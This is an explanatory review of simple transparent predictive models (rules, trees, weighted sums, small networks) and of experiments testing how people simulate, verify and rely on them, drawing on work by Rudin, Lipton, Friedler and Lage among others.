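# How people use simple transparent models: experiments with decision sets, trees, linear and logistic models, and small neural networks

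## What are simple transparent models, and how are people's uses of them tested?

A simple transparent model is a predictive model whose full calculation is short enough to show to the person who uses it. It may consist of a few if-then rules, a small tree of questions, or a sum of weighted numbers. A black box, by contrast, gives a prediction without showing how it was calculated. Transparent models are much older than machine learning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, mentions a 1928 points system that estimated the risk of parole violation, with points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Physicians have since devised hundreds of such scores. The credit-scoring company FICO uses weighted sums for its models, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the company gives interpretability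 as its motive. Today an algorithm often picks the rules or weights from data, though the result can look just like a model written by hand.

Even when a model's calculation is short enough to print, the people meant to use it may misread it, ignore it, or make a mistake by following it. Most of the founding experiments on these questions date from 2011 to 2021.

### Rules and trees

Several kinds of model can process the same made-up loan application. The applicant earns 30 thousand a year, owes 10 thousand and has one late payment on file.

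A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each of which a person can read on its own. For example, a rule might predict refusal if debt is above 8 thousand and there is at least one late payment. A complete definition also needs a default label for cases that satisfy no rule and a tie-breaking procedure for cases that satisfy several. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) provide both in *Interpretable Decision Sets*. In their datasets, 14% to 22% of cases needed one or the other, so the rules alone are sometimes not enough for a reader to work out the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) add in *No silver bullet* that an algorithm that avoids conflicts between rules only on the data it has seen can still produce rules that conflict on a new case.

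A decision list puts the rules in a fixed order and joins them with "else", so that each applies only if no earlier one did. Rudin gives a short example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Else, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Else, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
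- Else, predict no arrest.

What each rule in a decision list means depends on the rules above it. In a medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the third rule assigns diabetes to patients over a certain weight and age, but only if neither of the first two rules applies to them. It therefore excludes smokers over 50 with a respiratory illness and patients at risk of depression, though its own text mentions neither group. As a list gets longer, its later rules have more of these unstated conditions.

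A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a prediction. A two-level tree for the loan could first test whether income is at least 40 thousand. If it is, the tree then checks whether debt is below 20 thousand and, if so, approves the loan. If income is lower, it checks for late payments and approves the loan only if there are none. The applicant earns 30 thousand and has a late payment, so the tree refuses the loan without checking debt.

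Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that decision sets, lists and trees have the same expressive power, so a set can reproduce the boundaries that a tree or a list draws between classes. A researcher can therefore keep the predictions the same and vary only the form in which people read them.

### Weighted sums and curves

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results:

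f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The x's are the inputs, the β's are the weights, and β₀ is a starting value that is the same for every case. Together the weights describe the model completely. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that a larger weight means a larger contribution only when the inputs are on a common scale. For example, a weight of 0.1 for income measured in thousands becomes 0.0001 when income is measured in single units of currency, although the model is the same.

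Logistic regression takes a sum of this kind, here called s, and converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a lender estimates the probability of repayment from the score −1 + 0.1 × income in thousands − 0.2 × debt in thousands − 1 × late payments, and approves the loan if that probability is at least 0.5. The applicant has an income of 30 thousand, a debt of 10 thousand and one late payment, so the score is −1 + 3 − 2 − 1 = −1. The probability is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27, so the lender refuses the loan.

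A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of exactly 0.5, so anyone who only wants the decision can skip the exponential and look at the score's sign. The applicant needs one more point, which could come from 10 thousand more income, 5 thousand less debt, or a clean payment record. In the tree above, paying off debt would not have changed this applicant's outcome. The effect of a point on the probability is harder to see from the formula. Going from −1 to 0 adds 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 adds about 3.

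Users of some transparent models can skip that step. Rudin reproduces a scoring system for the risk of rearrest with five items, each worth plus or minus one point, and a table that converts the total into a risk. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. These figures lie on the logistic curve, shifted by one point, but the user only has to add up the points and look up the risk.

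An additive model, or generalized additive model, replaces each weight with a curve. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write it as:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Here E[y | x] is the expected outcome for a case with inputs x, each f is the curve for one input, and g is a link function that converts the expected outcome to the scale of the sum. If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear when g makes no conversion and is logistic regression when g is the logistic conversion. In the loan example, a curve could let income matter a lot up to 40 thousand and hardly at all above that. The user reads the model as a few graphs.

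Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into those graphs, because quite different curves can fit the data about equally well when inputs are correlated. They generated artificial data and fitted additive models to two different selections of three inputs. The typical prediction errors were close (0.528 and 0.539), but one model attributed part of the outcome to an input that the other left out. Someone looking at either model's graphs would see correctly how it makes its predictions but could still form a wrong idea of what drives the outcome in the world.

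### Readable models and explanations of black boxes

Rules, trees and weighted sums can also be used to explain another model. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) train small decision sets to imitate a black box. Such a decision set may look exactly like a transparent model, but the black box calculates the predictions, and the rules only approximate that calculation.

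Rudin's case for transparent models starts from that gap. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because people could predict with the explanation instead. So if the black box is still needed, its explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that agrees on every prediction can misdescribe how the black box works, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation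 with age and criminal history in the data.

A model can also be a black box because it is secret, as COMPAS is. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read the model if its owner published it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so with a 1% rate of typing errors, more than half of all completed surveys would contain at least one error. The three-rule list quoted earlier had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin argues that models often perform this similarly when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared measurements, and reports a project on New York's electrical grid in which the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin then proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin grants that finding such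 a model can take a lot of computation and expert time, but holds that a flawed decision about bail or treatment is worse.

Most of this argument is about what models compute, but parts of it depend on how people behave. Rudin writes that a judge with a transparent model could see directly that the score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin also claims that researchers with an interpretable model would certainly have noticed that their x-ray classifier was relying on the word "portable" in the image. These are predictions about what people would notice, and the paper supports them with cases, not experiments.

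In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton distinguishes several meanings of transparency. The strictest is simulatability: a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but limited human capacity restricts how long it can be. Lipton therefore argues that no linear model, rule system or tree is interpretable simply because of its type. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the test, and a compact neural network might be easier to step through than an unwieldy list of rules.

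A full decision tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 questions, but any single case passes through only ten of them. Lipton therefore distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work of computing one prediction. A person could compute a prediction without understanding the model as a whole.

Decomposability is a looser standard that requires each input, weight and step to make sense by itself. Lipton objects that a weight's meaning depends on which other inputs are in the model. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill.

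Lipton's and Rudin's positions are closer than their titles suggest. Like Lipton, Rudin says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition. Rudin favours algorithms that penalise a model for its size. At one setting, such an algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The two disagree about what to do when the readable model is less accurate or hard to find. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy a prejudice against new methods, and allows that an after-the-fact explanation can be useful, though it can also mislead. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required choosing between accuracy and readability.

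Marques-Silva and Ignatiev have since raised the same doubt about small models. The path a case takes through a tree can include tests that make no difference to the result. In their tic-tac-toe example, two of the five features in a certain position determine the prediction, whatever the others are. They conclude that even trees and lists need a computed explanation that removes the unnecessary tests. Their argument is a logical one and does not establish whether human readers find those tests much of a burden.

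### What the experiments measure

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) says that claims of interpretability had long rested on "you'll know it when you see it," and calls for evidence from tasks instead. The most convincing evidence would come from experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. Simplified tasks with lay participants are cheaper and easier to control. Counting rules or weights requires no participants, but a count is a good measure only to the extent that evidence from people shows it tracks understanding.

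Two of their tasks have become standard. In forward simulation, a participant sees the model (or an explanation of it) and a case, and has to say what the model will output. Because the model refuses the loan applicant, "refuse" is the correct answer even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. When the output is a number, the natural score is the distance between the guess and the model's prediction. In a counterfactual task, the participant sees a case with its output and has to find a change to the case that would produce a different output, such as cutting the applicant's debt by 5 thousand. A variant in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives people an altered case and asks them to predict the new output, which is easier to mark because there is only one correct answer.

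Researchers often record response time as well. A slow answer may be good enough for a scientist who has hours to study a model but useless at a hospital bedside. Response time is only informative alongside accuracy, because people can answer quickly by guessing.

The remaining measures concern what people do with a prediction once they have it. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model. For numerical estimates a common measure is the weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, define as:

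weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first values an apartment at $600,000, learns that the model predicts $1,000,000, and settles on $700,000, the weight of advice is 100,000 / 400,000 = 0.25. It would be 0.5 if the person had chosen the midpoint and 1 if they had adopted the model's figure. Unlike the final estimate alone, this measure distinguishes people who moved towards the model's prediction from people who happened to start near it. However, the formula ignores direction, so a person who drops to $500,000 after seeing the prediction also scores 0.25. The fraction is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction.

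High reliance is good only if the model is right. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice of all kinds and found that researchers count these errors in different ways. In ten experiments, they checked only whether the final decision followed good advice and departed from bad advice. This method counts people as overrelying if they were already wrong and then received the same wrong answer as advice, even though the advice may not have influenced them. In another ten, researchers used a stricter method from 2023 that counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the two already agree, researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome.

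An invented set of yes-or-no decisions shows how the stricter approach works. A participant disagrees with the model at first in 30 cases.

| First decision | Model | What the person does | Name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the model | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Underreliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance | 4 |

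The participant switched in 21 of 30 cases, or 70%, counting both helpful and harmful switches. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis divides the 6 harmful switches by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. Dividing them by the 10 cases in which the model was wrong gives 60%. Both rates correctly describe the same behaviour, so rates from different experiments are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

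Decision accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, was the most common objective measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. Employers and patients presumably care about it most, but it is a poor measure of people's own judgement. Someone who always copies a model that is right 90% of the time will be equally accurate without catching a single error. Self-reported trust is even less closely tied to behaviour. Researchers ask people to rate their confidence in the model, often on a five- or seven-point scale, but a person may rate a system highly and still overrule it, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Most of the experiments in the review collected some kind of rating as well as behavioural measures.

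In what is now the usual procedure, participants decide alone, then see the model's prediction and may revise their decision. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used this design at least in part. It makes the counts in the table possible, but it is somewhat artificial, because many real users see the prediction before they have formed a view. Participants were mostly lay people or online workers (in 20 of the 22 experiments), and seven experiments simulated the AI. Results from such settings may not carry over to judges or loan officers.

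A person can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the loan applicant's file contains a letter from the bank admitting that the late payment was a clerical error. A loan officer reads it and decides to approve the loan. The officer then sees that the model recommends refusal, works through the weights, correctly gets −1 and 0.27, and refuses the loan, believing that the model must be right because the arithmetic is. The officer has done the forward simulation perfectly, but the refusal is an instance of overreliance, and it is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. In that case, a colleague who can't follow the formula and relies on the letter fails the simulation test but makes the better decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a related difference between measures in their experiments. People who saw the weights of a small linear model were better at anticipating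 its predictions than people who didn't, but followed them no more closely.

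## Can people work out a model's prediction by hand?

Researchers can test simulatability, Lipton's strictest standard of transparency, by giving people a model and a case and checking whether they arrive at the model's answer. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) did this with 1,000 people recruited online. Each person received three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For each model, they first worked out the output for a given case (forward simulation), then answered a "what if" question that asked for the new output after a small change to one input.

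To show why this matters, the researchers give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer could simulate the model to check that the score is correct, and could change an input to find out whether a client of another race or sex would have received a different score, which might be grounds for a challenge. People in the field commonly assumed that trees and logistic regressions allow this sort of checking and that neural networks don't, but hardly anyone had tested this on people.

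### Data and worksheets

The inputs were whole numbers named by letters. They had no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't draw on knowledge of subjects like loans or medicine. Friedler and colleagues made each dataset by drawing 10,000 random points, with each input centred on 0 (standard deviation 100). They picked one input and labelled a point Yes if that input was zero or more and No if it was negative. For three datasets they then rotated the points, so that the label depended on all the inputs together. They left a fourth dataset, with two inputs, unrotated because they thought it might produce especially readable models. They describe the rotated datasets as having two, four and eight inputs, though the logistic worksheet they reproduce has five. Every trained model was right on at least 99% of new cases, so no model seemed simple merely because it fitted badly.

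In rotated data of this kind, the boundary between Yes and No is a slanted straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Logistic regression suits such data because its weighted sum produces this kind of boundary. A tree tests one input at a time, so it has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase. The tree that the researchers reproduce has only two inputs, yet some cases pass through ten questions.

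The tree was drawn as an ordinary flow chart. Participants started at the left, used the inputs to answer each question, followed the branch for that answer, and read the label at the end.

For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet that required only arithmetic. They multiplied each input by its weight, wrote the products in boxes, added them up and added a constant. They then put the total into the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), which the instructions suggested typing into Google's search bar, and marked Yes if the result was at least 0.5. As in the loan example, the sign of the total was enough to determine the answer, so rounding e to 2.7 made no difference, and typing in the formula gave participants an extra chance to make a mistake.

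A neural network of this type consists of layers of such sums. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the results and a constant. A unit in a hidden layer, which lies between the inputs and the output, passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. These values become the inputs of the next layer. Participants worked through one page of sums for each layer, then used the same final formula as for the logistic regression.

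Participants did not get new worksheets for the "what if" questions. In a shorter workshop version with the same title, Slack, Friedler and colleagues explain that participants could see the figures they had already filled in, but nobody led them through the calculation again. Participants had to decide for themselves what to redo.

### A neural network worked by hand

One of the networks has two inputs, a and b. Friedler and colleagues print a case with its boxes filled in, where a is −85 and b is −17.

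The first page has three sums, called f, g and h. For f, the participant multiplies −85 by −2.42 to get 205.7, multiplies −17 by 0 to get 0, and adds the constant 0.84. The total is 206.54, which is positive, so f stays at that value. The sum for g is 16.42. The sum for h is −112.91, which is negative, so h becomes 0.

On the second page, the participant uses f, g and h as inputs for three more sums, j, k and l. All three are negative, so they become 0. On the last page, the participant multiplies these zeros by their weights and adds the constant, which gives −4.78. The formula turns −4.78 into about 0.009, which is below 0.5, so the answer is No.

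In the "what if" question, a changes from −85 to −89 and b stays the same. The table below gives each sum for both cases, with an arrow where a negative total becomes 0.

| Value | Sum | a = −85 | a = −89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | −2.42a + 0b + 0.84 | 206.54 | 216.22 |
| g | −0.21a + 0.05b − 0.58 | 16.42 | 17.26 |
| h | 1.32a + 0.06b + 0.31 | −112.91 → 0 | −118.19 → 0 |
| j | 0f + 0g + 0h − 0.83 | −0.83 → 0 | −0.83 → 0 |
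| k | −1.02f − 0.89g + 0.81h + 4.09 | −221.19 → 0 | −231.82 → 0 |
| l | −0.39f − 0.23g + 0.31h − 0.73 | −85.06 → 0 | −89.03 → 0 |
| Final total | 0j + 2k + 0.57l − 4.78 | −4.78 | −4.78 |

The change makes f and g a little larger, which pushes k and l further below 0. They still become 0, so the final total doesn't change and the answer is still No.

The researchers describe the network as having one hidden layer with three units, but the example printed on the worksheet has two such layers, f to h and j to l. With two inputs, a participant has to do 18 multiplications for the printed network. One hidden layer would require nine, and a logistic regression on the same inputs requires two.

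### How many people got the answers right

Friedler and colleagues analysed 930 of their 1,000 participants. They left out 18 who got a simple addition wrong and another 52 who said they hadn't done their best. Emails from participants suggested that many who said this had worked hard and merely lacked confidence, so leaving them out may make the models look slightly easier to work through by hand than they were.

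| Model | Forward simulation right | "What if" question right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so the percentages make participants look better at the task than they are. The researchers chose eight cases for each model and dataset so that half of the correct answers were Yes. The changed input altered the answer in half of the cases, so repeating the first answer was no better than guessing. A person who guesses on both tasks has a 25% chance of getting both right.

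If we correct roughly for guessing by assuming that everyone either worked out the answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, about 54% of participants simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. The assumption is too simple, since people can also try to work out the answer and make a mistake, such as dropping a minus sign. Still, 27% is low for logistic regression, which textbooks treat as readable, especially since participants had step-by-step instructions and could use a calculator.

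Five of the six results for single tasks were clearly better than guessing. The exception was the "what if" question for the network, where 54% were right (95% confidence interval 49% to 59%). Friedler and colleagues call a model locally interpretable, meaning that people can follow it for one case and small changes to that case, only if people can do both tasks. By that definition, the tree and the logistic regression were locally interpretable, but the network was not.

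People simulated the network clearly better than chance, so its failure was not in simulation. Participants gave 592 correct answers for logistic regression and 556 for the network, but this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had considered. The correction multiplied each p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally easy to simulate) by 28. Without it, the p-value for this gap would be about 0.046. The experiment therefore leaves open whether one model is easier to simulate than the other.

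People had more trouble with some models than others when one number in the input changed. Among those who had simulated the tree correctly, 83% also got its "what if" question right. The figure was 72% for logistic regression and 61% for the network, which is not far above guessing.

This is partly because a "what if" question requires different work for each model. With a tree, the person repeats the simulation, tracing the chart again with the new number, which probably explains why the two scores for the tree are almost identical. In a logistic regression, only one product changes, so someone who understands the sum can adjust the old total. If an input with a weight of 0.5 falls by 4, the total falls by 2. In a network, the same change can affect every sum on the first page and every page after that.

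The choice of cases also made the arithmetic harder to get right. The researchers usually changed an input by only about 10, in data with a standard deviation of 100. A change that small would rarely alter the prediction for a randomly chosen point, so they had to pick many points close to the decision boundary to get a different prediction in half the cases. Near the boundary, the total in a logistic regression is close to 0, so a small arithmetic mistake can give it the wrong sign.

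### Counting operations as a measure of effort

To compare models of different types and sizes, Friedler and colleagues proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a particular case. They wrote plain versions of the three prediction programs and used a tracing tool to count each arithmetic and true-or-false operation. The count measures the work needed for one prediction, not the size of the whole model.

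In the example tree, the case a = −80, b = 200 reaches its answer after five questions. At each question, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of a branch, and decides which way to go. Those three operations per question add up to 15. Looking up the final answer and checking that it is final add two more, for a total of 17. The case a = −64, b = 115 goes through ten questions in the same tree and needs 32 operations, so it should take a person about twice as long.

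The researchers preregistered the predictions that, as the count rose, people who answered correctly would take longer and accuracy would fall. Time rose with the count on both tasks, though on the "what if" questions the pattern was clearest for trees. Participants earned $3.50, an average of $6.37 an hour, which implies that the whole survey, with two questions about each of three models, took about 33 minutes.

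Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but logistic regressions and networks showed no clear trend. The researchers suggest that the counts for those two models may have covered too narrow a range. In a tree, the count varies from case to case because different cases take paths of different lengths. In the other two models, every case requires the same sums, so the count changes only with the number of inputs.

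The operation count is also a crude measure of human effort, as Friedler and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing −80 with a threshold and multiplying −218 by a two-decimal weight each count as one operation, but most people would find the comparison much easier. The program also has to check whether a branch has ended, which a reader can see at a glance. The count is therefore more convincing for ranking cases within one type of model than for comparing a tree with a weighted sum.

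### Arithmetic and understanding

The experiment gives quite firm evidence that people made fewer mistakes with trees than with logistic regressions or small networks when using these worksheets and data. It is much less certain that they understood the trees better.

A person can calculate the worked network's answer correctly without understanding the rule it follows. If b stays at −17 and a is −1, the final total is −3.25 and the answer is No. If a is 0, the total is 1.69 and the answer is Yes. The answer switches at the same place when b is 200 or −200. In effect, the network checks whether a is negative, which a tree can do with a single question. The network presumably came from the unrotated dataset, where the sign of one input decides the label.

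Someone could fill in every box of that worksheet correctly without noticing the rule. They would get the same forward simulation score as someone who noticed it and could quickly answer any "what if" question about the network. The simulation results for the network therefore measure whether people can follow instructions and handle negative decimals more than whether they understood what the model does.

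Scoring only the final Yes or No can also miss arithmetic errors, because a participant can make a large mistake and still end up on the correct side of 0.5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues avoided this problem in their house-price experiments by measuring how close people came to a linear model's numerical prediction.

Layout is another reason for caution. Friedler and colleagues deliberately left out graphics that might have given people a higher-level view of the models, and stress that their results apply to the models together with these layouts. A flow chart is a convenient picture of a tree, but the logistic worksheet was a column of multiplications with an unnecessary exponential at the end. The tree's lead might have been smaller if participants had only had to check whether the total was positive.

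The lack of meaning in the data could have made people's answers more or less accurate. A loan officer who calculates that a higher income lowers the chance of repayment may suspect a mistake and recheck the sum, but nobody can do that with inputs called a and b. On the other hand, people who know the subject may answer with what they believe about the applicant instead of what the model predicts. Meaningless inputs remove that temptation, which makes for a cleaner test of calculation but a poorer test of how professionals would use the model.

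The experiment also cannot separate the effect of model type from the effect of the amount of work, because every network required more operations than every logistic regression. People may have found networks harder because results pass through hidden layers, or because there was more to calculate. To find out, researchers would need to compare a logistic regression with many inputs and a network small enough to require the same number of operations. Later experiments also suggest that the tree's lead depends on the data, so it cannot be treated as a general rule.

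### A decision tree for a video game

A more recent study, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), used decisions with more than two possible answers. It asked 50 people to work out which of nine actions a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had trained the tree to copy the choices of a black-box deep neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The tree's inputs were 16 numbers that the network had extracted from the screen. These numbers have no names or obvious meaning, so participants were again following a procedure without knowing what the quantities stood for.

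Each participant answered four questions. In one, feature 2 was 6187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6892.513. These questions fit a tree from an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). That tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6694.608. All three are true here, so a participant needs three comparisons and no arithmetic to reach the tree's output, action 7.

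The tree in the 2026 paper begins with feature 13, but the four questions give no value for that feature, so participants probably read the older tree. The researchers built the older tree from a small set of points near the boundaries between actions, whereas they trained the 2026 tree on all the situations the network encountered during play. Participants' performance with the older tree is therefore only indirect evidence about the 2026 tree.

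In the 2025 version, 30 people with training in this kind of machine learning took the same kind of test. Qian and colleagues chart the answers, response times and trust ratings of the 50 people in the 2026 study, but don't state an overall accuracy. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, though they acknowledge that they tested only one tree in one game. No participant worked with a weighted sum or tried to predict the actions without a tree, so the study can't confirm or overturn the 2019 ranking.

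The tree only approximates the network, so people who trace the tree correctly may still mispredict the network. In a moon-landing game in the same paper, one tree chose the same action as its network in only 78% of situations.

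## What makes a set of rules hard to follow?

Two decision sets that make the same predictions can take very different amounts of time to read. One may have more rules, longer rules, or a concept that the reader has to look up first. An algorithm that learns rules from data can limit any of these, but this often makes the rules less accurate, so its designers need to know what slows readers down most.

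A group at Harvard and Google tried to measure what makes rules hard to follow, using hand-written decision sets. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported a first round with 600 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reported a later round with 900 recruits and a wider range of tasks.

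### Rules about aliens

Friedler and colleagues named the inputs with letters to keep prior knowledge out of their experiment. Lage and colleagues used ordinary words but applied them to aliens. Participants read that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens. In the recipe version, the system had learned which foods each alien liked in different circumstances, such as at the weekend or when laughing. In the clinical version, it had learned which drugs suited each alien's symptoms.

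Participants answered questions about aliens, such as what a laughing alien likes to eat, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge or opinions. On a real question, such as how to treat a sore throat, some would have known more than others. Each question was about a new alien, so participants had no reason to apply what they had learned from the last one. An on-screen dictionary listed the foods in each food group and the drugs in each class. The invented drug names began with the same letter as their class (Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin were antibiotics) to make them about as easy to handle as the foods.

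The recipe and drug versions had the same logical structure and differed only in their words. The researchers could therefore check whether the results changed when the stakes were higher, since a mistake about a drug could be fatal rather than just unpleasant.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer report on the same experiments, gives the example rule "calm or nodding and sunny → spices or vegetables and grains". "And" is applied before "or", so the rule covers an alien that is calm, or one that is nodding in sunny weather. That alien would accept spices, or vegetables together with grains.

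### Size, concepts and repetition

The researchers varied the size of a decision set by giving it 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms on the output side of each line. They lengthened the output side because readers can skim the conditions for the words they need but have to read the whole output to find the answer.

They also varied the number of intermediate concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. The term comes from research on memory. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In a decision set, a chunk is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules. The researchers used 1, 3 or 5 chunks, and either gave each one a name and defined it on a separate line or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred.

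Finally, they varied how many times the conditions true of the alien appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5. More repetition means more lines that might be the right one.

An invented example shows the difference that a name makes. The first version defines a concept:

- "Restless" means humming or sneezing.
- If restless and at home → fruit or grains.
- If restless and travelling → dairy.
- If calm and at home → vegetables.

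The second version has the same rules without the name:

- If (humming or sneezing) and at home → fruit or grains.
- If (humming or sneezing) and travelling → dairy.
- If calm and at home → vegetables.

Suppose an alien is sneezing and at home. In the first version, none of the rules mentions sneezing. The reader has to find sneezing in the definition of "restless", remember that term, and look for a rule that combines "restless" with "at home". In the second version, one line contains everything the reader needs. Both versions give the same answer, fruit or grains.

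### Three questions about each alien

In the simulation task, participants chose foods or drugs that would suit the alien. In the verification task, they saw a recommendation and said whether it would suit the alien. For example, a bowl of rice would satisfy the sneezing alien at home because rice is a grain. In the counterfactual task, they also saw a change to one observation and said whether it would affect the alien's satisfaction. If the alien were travelling instead, the rice would no longer satisfy it, because only dairy would.

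There were six experiments, one for each combination of the three kinds of complexity and the two versions, with 150 recruits in each. The researchers asked participants to put accuracy first and speed second. The analysis included only people who got all three practice questions right, either on the first set or on a second, and more than half failed. After the researchers removed six more people who had spent over five minutes on a single question, 367 of the 900 remained. The results therefore describe people who learn formal rules fairly easily, and most of them were North Americans under 50.

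### What slowed people down

The table below gives the estimated effects from the 2019 experiments, with the clinical version first and the recipe version second. Times are for correct answers only, and people rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The full-range column multiplies the effect of one addition by the number of additions tested.

| What increased | People analysed | Extra seconds for each addition | Extra seconds over the full range | Extra difficulty for each addition |
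|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines (2 to 10) | 69; 59 | 1.2; 1.0 | 9; 8 | 0.05; 0.05 |
| Output terms (2 to 5) | 69; 59 | 2.4; 1.6 | 7; 5 | 0.12; 0.12 |
| Concepts (1 to 5) | 55; 62 | 6.0; 5.9 | 24; 24 | 0.18; 0.25 |
| Repetitions (2 to 5) | 52; 70 | 1.9; 0.9 | 6; 3 | 0.06; 0.07 |

Sessions averaged about 19 minutes, including the tutorial and practice, so an extra 24 seconds on one question is a lot. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow readers the most, followed by size, and that repetition slows them only a little.

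After a correction for the many tests, concepts had a statistically significant effect on time in both versions, lines and output terms had one in only one version, and repetition had no significant effect in either. The paper's text says that lines and output terms were significant in the recipe version, but the p-values in its table suggest it was the clinical version (for lines, p was 0.00001 in the clinical version and 0.003 in the recipe version). This discrepancy hardly affects the ranking, because the estimates were similar in both versions.

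A better reason to be careful with the ranking is that participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skim past most of the extra lines. So the experiment compared extra reasoning steps with extra text, and it isn't surprising that the steps took longer. Another is that the researchers wrote only one decision set for each combination of settings. If the set with five concepts happened to be awkward in some other way, recruiting more people would not have revealed it.

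The 2018 results differ, too. Narayanan and colleagues used only the verification task and kept 452 of their 600 recruits. Each extra line added 3.3 seconds in the clinical version and 3.8 in the recipe version, about three times as much as in 2019. Going from 2 lines to 10 therefore added 26 seconds in the clinical version and 30 in the recipe version, while going from 1 concept to 5 added 18 and 34. Lines and concepts thus slowed people about equally. Repetition again added less time than either, about 9 seconds over a range of 1 to 5, though its effect was significant in the recipe version. The evidence that repetition adds less time than lines or concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence about which of those two adds more.

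### Does it help to name a concept?

People were faster when the concept had no name and the rule spelled it out. The researchers had expected names to help, since a name breaks a complicated condition into smaller steps. The difference was 13 seconds in the clinical version and 8 in the recipe version in 2019, and 12 and 15 seconds in 2018. Participants in 2019 also rated the rules without names as slightly easier, although the difference was significant in only one version.

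Lage and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to find the answer in one long line rather than two short ones, or that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. Highlighting the observed conditions might reduce the difficulty.

Names had little chance to be useful in these experiments. Each named concept appeared only twice, and naming it never removed a rule, since every set had four rules plus the definitions. The names could also be arbitrary. In an example from the 2018 report, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing", so the word's usual meaning doesn't help. A doctor who reads a familiar term like "fever" in a rule, by contrast, may not need to look anything up.

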